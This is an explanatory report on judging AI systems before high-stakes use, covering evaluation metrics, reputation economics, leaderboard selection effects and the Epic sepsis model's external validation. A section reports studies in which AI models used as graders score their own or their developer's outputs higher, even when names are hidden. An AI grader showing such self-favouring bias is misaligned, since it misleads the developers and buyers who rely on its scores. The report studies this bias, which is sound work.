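# How AI Systems Should Be Evaluated Before High-Stakes Use, and What Developer Reputation Can Add

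## What a high-stakes role requires, and what a reputation can tell a buyer

AI systems now read mammograms, drive taxis, rank job applicants and flag welfare claims for investigation. Before a system starts such work, a hospital board, transport regulator, employer or ministry has to decide that it is reliable enough. They may base that decision on tests under conditions like those of the job, on the developer's reputation, or on the impression the system made when a few people tried it.

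A high-stakes role is a task in which a system's errors can cause death, injury, loss of rights or livelihood, or serious public harm. European law and US federal policy each have a legal category for such uses, with their own boundaries. The stakes depend on the task rather than the software. The same language model can suggest a holiday itinerary and draft a hospital discharge letter, but a wrong number in the letter is more likely to cause serious harm.

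### Why average accuracy is not enough

People usually judge an AI system's quality by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Most of these scores are averages that give the share of tasks the system got right. An average can mislead badly when the stakes are high.

A hypothetical screening tool reads 10,000 patient records, 100 of them from people with a dangerous condition. It raises an alert for 90 of those 100 people and for 495 of the 9,900 without it, so its accuracy is 95%. A tool that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate but would miss everyone with the condition.

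Two other figures are more useful to a hospital. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system detects, here 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of a system's alerts that are correct, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%, so about eleven of every thirteen alerts a nurse answers are false. Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were ill, it would be 67% for the same tool, which is one reason a result from one hospital may not hold at another.

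Whether the tool is worth having depends on how bad each kind of error is. It makes 505 errors to the silent tool's 100, but most of them are false alarms. It is still the better tool, despite its lower accuracy, if a missed patient is more than five and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who knows the ward has to judge how much worse a missed patient is, because no benchmark can determine that.

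Averages also hide whether a system fails at random or on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It divided reliability into twelve metrics under four headings: consistency between runs, robustness to small disturbances, predictability of failure, and safety, which includes the severity of errors. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Stronger models have appeared since, so that gap may have changed, but the distinction between capability and reliability still matters. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten, with its failures scattered at random, has only a 35% chance of finishing ten jobs without a mistake. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of jobs has the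 same average, but its owner can learn which jobs not to give it.

Failures also vary in severity. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so evaluators should examine everything the agent did as well as its final result. It also suggests measuring what accuracy leaves out, such as dangerous actions that nobody caught and the time people spend confirming the agent's decisions. A test of ordinary size may well contain no catastrophic failures.

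The harm an AI system causes depends on the people who act on its output as well as on its error rate. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition match, though no physical evidence tied him to the scene, and investigators later admitted the mistake. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, opens with his case as an example of what happens when officials treat an AI output as fact. A wrong match does little harm if an officer checks it first. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) says that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they cannot account for how people interpret an output and act on it. It lists over-reliance by users among the risks that benchmark tasks do not naturally bring out.

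### What a test has to include

*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for testing systems in context. The paper notes that benchmarks now inform release decisions, marketing and procurement guidelines, although a benchmark score gives no assurance about other domains or other groups of users. According to a count it cites, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations by December 2023 took account of how people and the system interact. Generative systems are also hard to measure because developers deliberately make them open-ended, the same input can produce different outputs, and a person's interactions with a chatbot may change over months.

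They propose borrowing from fields with older testing regimes, where measures track real risks and change as people learn more. Their example is car safety. The industry first focused on drivers' errors, through education and licences. As deaths kept rising, attention shifted to the "crashworthiness" of the car itself, and European rules later widened that idea to cover pedestrians and cyclists.

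Evaluators first have to decide whether they are testing a model or a system. The model is the core engine, and the system is the complete product around it, including document search, filters and tools. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a weakness that may lead a general model to invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments to process the wrong refund. A hospital or a bank uses the whole system, so a score for the model alone is weak evidence of how that system will perform.

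Representative conditions are test conditions that match the users, inputs, workload, tools and pressures of the intended role. For a medical documentation system, the institute recommends testing with summaries of consultations between clinicians and patients rather than multiple-choice questions. External validation means testing a system on data or at sites that its developer did not use to build it. It guards against a system that has learned little beyond the patterns in one hospital's records. An independent evaluator neither built the system nor gains from its approval. Independence matters because designing a test involves dozens of small choices about cases and scoring, and a developer has an interest in the outcome of each.

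Even a good test of outputs doesn't show whether using the system makes anyone better off. A randomised trial can test this. Evaluators randomly assign patients or cases to the system or to the usual practice, so that the two groups should differ in little else, and then compare outcomes. They should report any figure from a trial or test with a confidence interval, a range that reflects how far chance could have moved the result. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. If a system gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right, the 95% interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either side of 95%, compared with more than 4 points if it gets 95 of 100 right.

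Some harms appear only in use, at a scale no trial reaches. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of adverse events helped uncover myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Staged deployment applies the same caution to a launch by widening a system's use in steps, each allowed only after evidence from the step before. *The Evidence Ladder* sketches a version for a tool that shortlists job applicants, starting with an outside audit on data the developers have not seen. Two business units then try the tool for six months. If the selection rate for any group falls below an agreed level for two weeks running, the employer pauses the tool in that job family and investigates.

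There is no universal standard for setting the pass mark. The Singapore institute suggests deciding in advance which failures are unacceptable whatever the overall score, then fixing and retesting the system until they are gone. For everything else, it recommends comparing the system with an earlier version, people doing the same work, or similar systems.

This kind of evaluation costs money. Running HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones, according to Weidinger and colleagues, and benchmarks are among the cheaper evaluations. A buyer with a deadline and no laboratory has good reason to look for a substitute, and the obvious one is the developer's reputation.

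### Four kinds of trust in a developer

People who say they "trust the developer" may mean any of four things. Reputation is what buyers and the public believe about a developer's quality, even if that belief rests on advertising or sheer size. A track record is the documented performance of the developer's earlier systems, or of earlier versions of the same system. It is real evidence, but its value depends on how closely those systems resemble the new one. An organisational appraisal is a formal assessment of a developer's processes and culture, including how it builds and checks its software. The assessor may never run the product. An impression is a judgement of a system formed from demonstrations or casual use, without a fixed test. Impressions can be vivid, but *The Evidence Ladder* counts polished demonstrations as a thin form of proof because they show a system at its best and avoid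 awkward cases.

A hospital that calls its supplier "proven" could mean any of these, and should say which. Of the four, reputation has the most developed theory. Economists have argued for half a century that a good reputation can keep a seller honest even when buyers cannot inspect the goods.

### How a good name can keep quality up

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes the problem that reputation is supposed to solve. Its example is a used car, whose quality the owner knows but the buyer cannot see. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and an owner values a car at its quality while a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. Those cars are worth *p*/2 on average to their owners and three-quarters of *p* to buyers, so buyers will not pay *p*. Above 2, every owner would sell,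 but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car is sold at any price, even though every sale could have left both sides better off.

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the effects of uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name gives the buyer "a means of retaliation", because a disappointed customer can stop buying.

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) shows when that threat is strong enough. In their model it is the only safeguard, because no court enforces the promise of quality and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers tell one another about a cheat at no cost, so one deception loses the seller all its future business. The threat still fails if competition has driven the price down to the cost of making the high-quality product, because future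 sales then bring no profit above cost and the seller loses nothing by giving them up. Sellers keep quality high only if honesty earns them a continuing premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler call "protection money" and which a cheat would forfeit.

The condition is simple to write down. A seller keeps quality up while

one-time gain from cutting quality < yearly premium ÷ interest rate.

The right-hand side is the present value of a premium that continues indefinitely. At 10% interest, a premium of $2 million a year is worth $20 million, because $20 million in the bank would pay $2 million a year forever. A developer that could save $15 million by skipping a round of testing would lose more than it gained, so it does the testing. One that could save $25 million is better off cheating. At 20% interest, the premium is worth only $10 million, so the first developer is better off cheating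 too.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treated the premium as serving two purposes: it discourages the seller from cutting quality, and it repays the seller for the lean period spent building a reputation. The algebra is easiest to follow in an earlier working version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), which rearranges the same inequality. The premium must be at least the interest rate times the saving from cutting quality, so at 10% interest, a saving of 20 requires a premium of at least 2.

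In that version, the required premium also rises when buyers are slow to detect lower quality. Suppose the seller saves 20 a year until buyers notice. If they take *n* years, the premium has to be at least ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1) × 20, where *r* is the interest rate. That gives 2 for one year, as before, and 6.6 for three years. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance of observing the true quality in a given year, the required premium is ten times the original, or 20 a year. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase.

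### How the premises fare for AI

The argument holds only if buyers see failures, can trace them to the developer, and respond by buying elsewhere. It also requires that the premium they would withdraw is large enough, and that the next product resembles the last, so that a reputation earned on one is informative about the other. None of the economic models above was built for AI, so we reason from the theory to judge how well AI systems meet these conditions.

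Errors in high-stakes uses seem hard for buyers and users to see. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejects does not find out that a better tool would have put her through. A tumour that a system missed may come to light a year later, or after the patient has moved. Rare errors are even harder to judge. A clinic that puts 2,000 cases a year through a system with one grave error in 10,000 will have such an error about once in five years, and will struggle to tell whether the software is bad or the clinic was unlucky. Reputation can still work when information is imperfect. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models buyers who can judge quality only imperfectly even after use, and the better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more. But that mechanism depends on bad products leaving customers dissatisfied, and a user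 who is pleased with a fluent wrong answer stays and may recommend the product.

Tracing a failure is difficult for a different reason. Several parties contribute to an AI system's results. One company trains the model, another builds the product, the hospital connects it to its own records, and a doctor reads the output. The Singapore institute observes that when private data leaks, evaluators may have to test the components separately to learn whether the fault lay in the use of a tool or in the final output. Klein and Leffler explain in a footnote that if buyers cannot tell whose product failed, the whole industry loses future sales, and each firm has less reason to maintain its own quality.

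Buyers' responses are more mixed. Only the purchaser can retaliate in the way Akerlof describes, and in most high-stakes roles someone else suffers the harm. Robert Williams, for example, was not a customer of the facial recognition company. A police force or an employer may keep buying a tool whose mistakes harm other people, particularly if it has already rebuilt its procedures around the tool. Sometimes the public reacts instead. When an algorithm in the United Kingdom adjusted pupils' grades during the pandemic and marked down many from less advantaged schools, public anger forced a reversal. Those failures were many, simultaneous and easy to understand, and misread scans are unlikely to be all three.

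Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest because it has more future sales to lose. This counts somewhat in favor of the leading AI companies, which are growing very fast. But they also note that no premium is large enough if everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale. The firm will cheat in the final period, and because buyers expect that, it may as well cheat in the period before, and so on back to the first. An uncertain end date is less destructive, but a start-up close to running out of money has few future sales to protect. Even a thriving company's reputation offers limited protection, because the inequality compares the seller's saving with the seller's own loss and leaves out the patient's. If a failure would mean a loss of 500 for patients and 20 for the developer, the developer's reputation gives it reason to take only 20 worth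 of care.

The remaining condition is that the new product resembles the ones that earned the reputation. Akerlof thought that an old brand name on a new product assured the buyer of its quality. But Rasmusen (2012), extending the Klein–Leffler model in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, finds that a firm can carry its reputation over to another product only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. Reputation is even harder to carry over in AI, because developers replace their models every few months, an update can change a product after the buyer has signed, and the main evidence offered to a radiology department may be a reputation earned in computer coding.

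Visibility and resemblance seem the weakest of the five, followed closely by tracing. They are weakest in the roles where the stakes are highest, because grave errors are rare and the system has no record in a new role. Reputation should work much better for a tool that thousands of people use daily and whose mistakes they notice at once.

These models also rest on a largely unstated assumption that sellers know the quality of what they sell. In Akerlof's model, the owner knows whether the car is a lemon. In Klein and Leffler's model and in Shapiro's, the firm chooses its quality and knows what it has chosen. But a developer whose system enters a hospital for the first time may know no more than the hospital about how it will perform there. The developer can be honest, with every incentive to protect its name, and still supply a system that does not work. Reputation discourages developers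 from cutting corners, but when a developer doesn't know how its system will perform, only a test can show it.

Testing and reputation can reinforce each other, however. In Shapiro's model, a minimum quality standard reduces what a seller can gain by cutting corners. If a compulsory test ruled out the worst shortcuts and lowered the possible saving from 20 to 12, a premium of 1.2 would be enough to deter the seller from cutting corners, instead of 2. Published results should also help, because buyers would find out sooner if the seller had cut corners.

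A buyer, a regulator or a patient can therefore put the same three questions to the history of any system in a high-stakes role, be it a hospital alert or a driverless taxi:

1. What did anyone test, and under what conditions?
2. Where that testing was missing or fell short of the role, what stood in for it?
3. What happened once people used the system?

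## How well impressions, rankings and brand names track performance

A buyer who cannot formally test a system can try it for an afternoon, ask people who use it, look it up in a public ranking, or choose a developer with a familiar name. Several experiments have compared such judgements with measured performance. One of the most careful studied programmers, who work with AI tools all day and ought to notice whether the tools help.

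### Programmers who felt faster than they were

In the first half of 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had on average five years' experience of their project. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the programmer could use AI on it. The order matters because a programmer who already knew whether AI was allowed could have picked a job to suit the tool.

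The programmers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each and were allowed to use AI on 136 of them. On those, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The trial's participants had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it added 19%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, took 119, and afterwards believed they had taken 80. Outside experts who read a description of the study were even further off. Economists predicted savings of 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

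These people predicted fairly well how long individual jobs would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. But they misjudged how much difference the tool made, because they couldn't see how long the same job would have taken without it. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. Some said the work took less effort, and one guess is that this made it feel quicker.

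Sixteen people is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The projects were also unusually hard for an AI tool to help with, because they averaged over a million lines of code and the programmers already knew them intimately. AI might well have saved time for a newcomer to a small project. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is better supported than the slowdown itself, because even at the low end of the interval AI saved them no time.

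The tools have improved since. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. Ten programmers from the first trial took part again, and this time they needed 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The newcomers needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR doesn't trust either figure and suspects that the true gain is larger. Some programmers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join admitted holding back jobs they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

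So the 19% slowdown is out of date as a description of AI coding tools, and programmers who now say the tools speed them up are probably right. It is unclear whether they are right about the amount, because METR's update has no new comparison of belief with measurement, and METR warns that self-reported gains can be quite unreliable. Programmers' expectations may still carry some information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on jobs that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

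### Turning votes into a score

Public rankings pool thousands of individual impressions, any one of which may be wrong. The best known is Chatbot Arena, whose operator was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Counting wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank sports players. Every model has a score, and the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one beats the other:

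chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)).

A computer then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models can be compared without a direct matchup, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. Under this formula, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

A high score means that visitors liked the answers, which may still be wrong. A visitor who asks about a drug dose, for example, may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct.

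Replacing the voters with AI graders, a common way to save money, doesn't obviously help. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five AI models re-judged 4,000 Arena contests. Their typical agreement with the human vote was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking of the systems also depended heavily on the grader, and its correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Each contest had only one human vote, though, so some of the disagreement may come from careless voters.

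### Publishing the best of several scores

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million contests and found that a few large companies had made heavy use of this private testing. Meta had 27 private variants on Arena in the period before it released Llama 4. Developers could see all their scores and publish only the one they preferred. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, as the paper discloses.

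A developer that tests several variants and publishes only the highest score can outrank a better model, even if every vote is genuine. Suppose a developer has five equally good variants, each with a true score of 1200. A score based on about 1,200 votes has a standard error of roughly 10 points, so the five might score 1188, 1195, 1200, 1205 and 1212. The developer publishes 1212. A rival enters a single model with a true score of 1208, scores 1208 and ranks lower. On average, the best of five such scores is 12 points too high, the best of ten 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

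Singh and colleagues tried this on the real ranking by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still gains four places from that noise.

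The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. LMArena's figure looks about right for the gain from luck alone, since the arithmetic behind the example above gives 14 points for the same case.

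But variants usually differ in quality as well. If their true scores also vary by about 10 points, the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average, with half of that lead due to luck and half to real differences in quality. LMArena sees the real half as a service to developers, because it helps them find their best model. That seems fair when the developer then releases that model. But as the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog, the Llama 4 model that did so well on the ranking was not the one Meta released to the public.

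LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Under its September 2025 rules, developers can still submit several variants, but LMArena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. Fresh votes correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the developer tuned the model to please Arena's voters. A buyer who reads the ranking in launch week also sees the uncorrected score.

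Small differences in rank mean very little, even without private testing. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their results on fixed benchmarks. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. They also found that hidden selection distorts rankings less when the variants are near-copies that fail on the same questions. Depending on how alike they are, 27 such variants increase the lead needed to be convincing only as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. On Arena, different voters judge each variant on different requests, so the chance errors in the variants' scores should be closer to independent.

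### The same output under another name

Arena hides models' names until people have voted, but most buyers see the name first. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how that affects people's judgments. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Everyone first read a page introducing the model, but for two-thirds of them the page described a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Before using their model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for people who had read about a weaker one, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The gap was smaller after three tasks but had not closed.

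People produced better work with stronger models, and the model's description had no clear effect on quality. The quality of their work also didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions changed with whether the model had met expectations and how confident people felt using it. However, GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' at only 0.30, though the raters agreed with one another no better. Scores this noisy could hide a modest link between performance and opinion.

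Morabito and colleagues varied the model's standing within one developer's range, so their result is more about "newest and best" than about the developer's name. There is little evidence on how developers' names affect people's trust. Most experiments compare human with AI authorship. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), for example, found that readers gave comments an average trust rating of 3.69 with a human label and 2.93 with an AI label. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of students, found that reputation did not significantly predict trust after accounting for other qualities, but a survey about one product can't show what would happen under a rival's name. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that presents the same answer to people as the work of OpenAI, Google or an unknown start-up.

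*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment that attached different indicators of reliability to chatbot answers. The indicators had small effects on trust, and these largely disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. This suggests that labels matter most when people learn this late or never, as often happens in high-stakes work.

Many developers now use AI models to score other models, and brand names can sway those scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts, then asked all three to judge the posts with no label, the true label or a false one. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Claude chose its own posts as best 60% of the time under their true label, but 18% of the time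 when they carried Gemini's name. Quality ratings changed less than these choices did, by up to 12 points out of 100.

Thirty blog posts is a small sample, and a larger preregistered study found smaller average effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) took four texts that he had written himself and changed only the filename, which attributed each text to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, a named person or nobody. Three current models gave 10,944 marks out of ten. Averaged over the texts, the names shifted marks by 0.3 of a point at most, and no grader consistently favoured its own developer by much. These small averages don't rule out larger effects on a single document. For one text, the gap between two names reached 0.85, not far below the largest shift that Saraf and colleagues saw. The direction of the effect also varied between texts. When Claude was the grader, its own name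 lowered the mark for a book extract by 0.56 points compared with rivals' names, but raised the mark for an exam answer by 0.75.

A grader may also score work differently when told the work is its own, apart from any effect of brand. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate lists of story ingredients labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Lists labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made them.

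Hiding names is easy and removes one source of error, but it won't make an AI grader impartial. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared eight graders on 200 medical questions, both with names hidden and with names shown. The graders favoured their own models in both conditions. They did so slightly less when they could see the names, though the difference was statistically clear for only one of the eight. A grader may still recognise the author by style when names are hidden. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading models can often recognise who or what wrote a passage from a single sample.

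### When an impression counts as evidence

Informal impressions have nonetheless revealed problems that didn't show up in the numbers. When Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place on Arena, users were puzzled because it didn't seem that good to them. The likely reason, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality". The Cohere audit began when staff noticed that their own model seemed to come up in few contests. METR learned what was wrong with its second experiment largely by listening to the programmers in it.

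An expert trying out a system can follow up an odd answer and so find failures that the designers of a fixed test did not think of. For example, a pharmacist who sees a drug-information tool confuse two medicines with similar names can try ten more such pairs. If the mistake recurs, that is good evidence of a fault. This does not require a large sample, because one confirmed case refutes a claim that the tool never confuses medicines.

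The same session is poor evidence of how often the tool fails, because the pharmacist was looking for errors. It is even weaker evidence that the tool is safe. Fifty correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, even if the questions were typical of the job, and questions that people make up at a demonstration are rarely typical.

Expertise alone doesn't make an impression reliable, as METR's programmers were experts too. The pharmacist can look up the right answer in a reference book, but the programmers couldn't see how long the job would have taken without AI. An impression deserves much more weight when the person can check it on the spot than when it depends on a comparison they can't see, such as whether a tool saves time or whether one supplier's product is better than another's. A hospital can make better use of its pharmacist's discovery by recording the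 exact question and software version, having a colleague repeat the question without knowing the supplier, and adding it to the tests that every later version has to pass.

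## A hospital sepsis alert adopted before outside testing

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors miss many cases. By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals were using a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to alert staff to patients who were developing sepsis. Epic Systems, which built the program, also supplies those hospitals' electronic records system. The first study presented as an independent validation did not come out until June of that year, after hospitals had already started using the program.

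Several times an hour, the model reads a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures from the record, applies a weight to each, and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic set the weights using 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

### Why hospitals adopted it

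Indirect evidence suggests that hospitals adopted the alert more for convenience than because of the developer's reputation. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) attribute the spread of such alerts to "ease of integration" with the records system and to loose federal regulation in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Researchers had published many sepsis models, but few hospitals used them. Records vendors filled the gap by building alerts into software that clinicians already had open, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation. Epic's records system was in 56% of US hospitals and health systems, which could license the model as an added feature. Hospitals also had a reason to want a sepsis tool, because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less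 accurate than claimed*.

Hospitals also had Epic's own accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues complained of an "underbelly" of confidential performance documents that no outside reviewer had checked. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that customers could read the accuracy figures and the full formula. Both may be right, since a customer could read Epic's results and still have no independent results to compare them with. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, for example, had licensed the model when Karandeep Singh, who chaired its machine learning committee, noticed that nobody had independently checked the model's performance.

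The documented reasons for adopting the alert are easy installation and Epic's own figures. Epic's market position mattered at least partly because it made installation easy. Its reputation may also have helped, since a hospital that trusts a company with all its patient records may well trust its sepsis score.

### What the Michigan researchers found

Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis similar to those used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which rely on clinical signs such as failing organs. By that definition, 2,552 stays, or 7%, involved sepsis. The researchers set the alert threshold at 6, the score Michigan Medicine had adopted.

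The area under the curve, or AUC, is the usual measure of how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. Here, it is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

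The AUC doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its alert threshold or on how common sepsis is, so a ward can't use it to predict the number of alerts. At a threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%. The model would have raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

In 1,000 hospital stays at these rates, about 66 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them and miss 44. It would also flag 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis, so staff would have 181 patients to check, about eight for each sepsis case it flagged. If staff checked a patient every time the score rose above the threshold, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would make 109 checks for each case they found.

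Counting all 22 correct alerts overstates the model's value. In about 17 of those cases, doctors gave timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The study excluded stays in which the program could show an alert, so these doctors acted without one. The alert could have led to earlier treatment for the other five or so. Another 18 patients would have had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

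That is one patient who might benefit for every 38 alerts. If each check took five minutes, nurses would work about three hours for a chance to treat one dangerous illness sooner, which many hospitals would accept. But this calculation only holds if nurses check the thirty-eighth alert as carefully as the first. Staff who get many false alarms tend to start ignoring them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

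### What counted as sepsis, and when

Singh traced the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to two choices Epic made in developing the model. First, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign to charge for care. Hospitals and even departments bill differently, so a model trained on codes partly learns the billing habits of the places that supplied them. Second, Epic dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to detect cases that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised them, but hospitals most need help with the cases their doctors miss.

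Signs of both problems had been public for more than two years. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) studied 8,206 stays at five hospitals in the University of Colorado's health system, which had licensed the model in 2017. One member of the team worked for Epic. The AUC was 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score, and 44% of the patients who reached the alert threshold had sepsis. But the researchers counted anyone with a diagnosis code for sepsis, which put the rate at 18% of stays. At Michigan's rate of 7%, only about 20% of the patients flagged by a model with the same sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag) would have sepsis.

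The Colorado study also found that patients reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff drew blood for their first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model wasn't running in the emergency departments, which may explain some of that delay.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record and raises the model's score at 12:15, and at one o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before one o'clock credits the model with 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs.

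Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters by scoring the same model three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, with an earlier cut-off each time. For patients who developed sepsis, the earliest cut-off excluded every score after staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria.

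| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest test, the model did slightly worse than a coin toss. Leakage explains only part of the fall, because a model also has less data early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Between the second and third tests, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger drop suggests that Epic's model, which used antibiotics as an input, relied on what staff had already done. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who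 worked on the study, said she suspects that some of the data reflected clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis.

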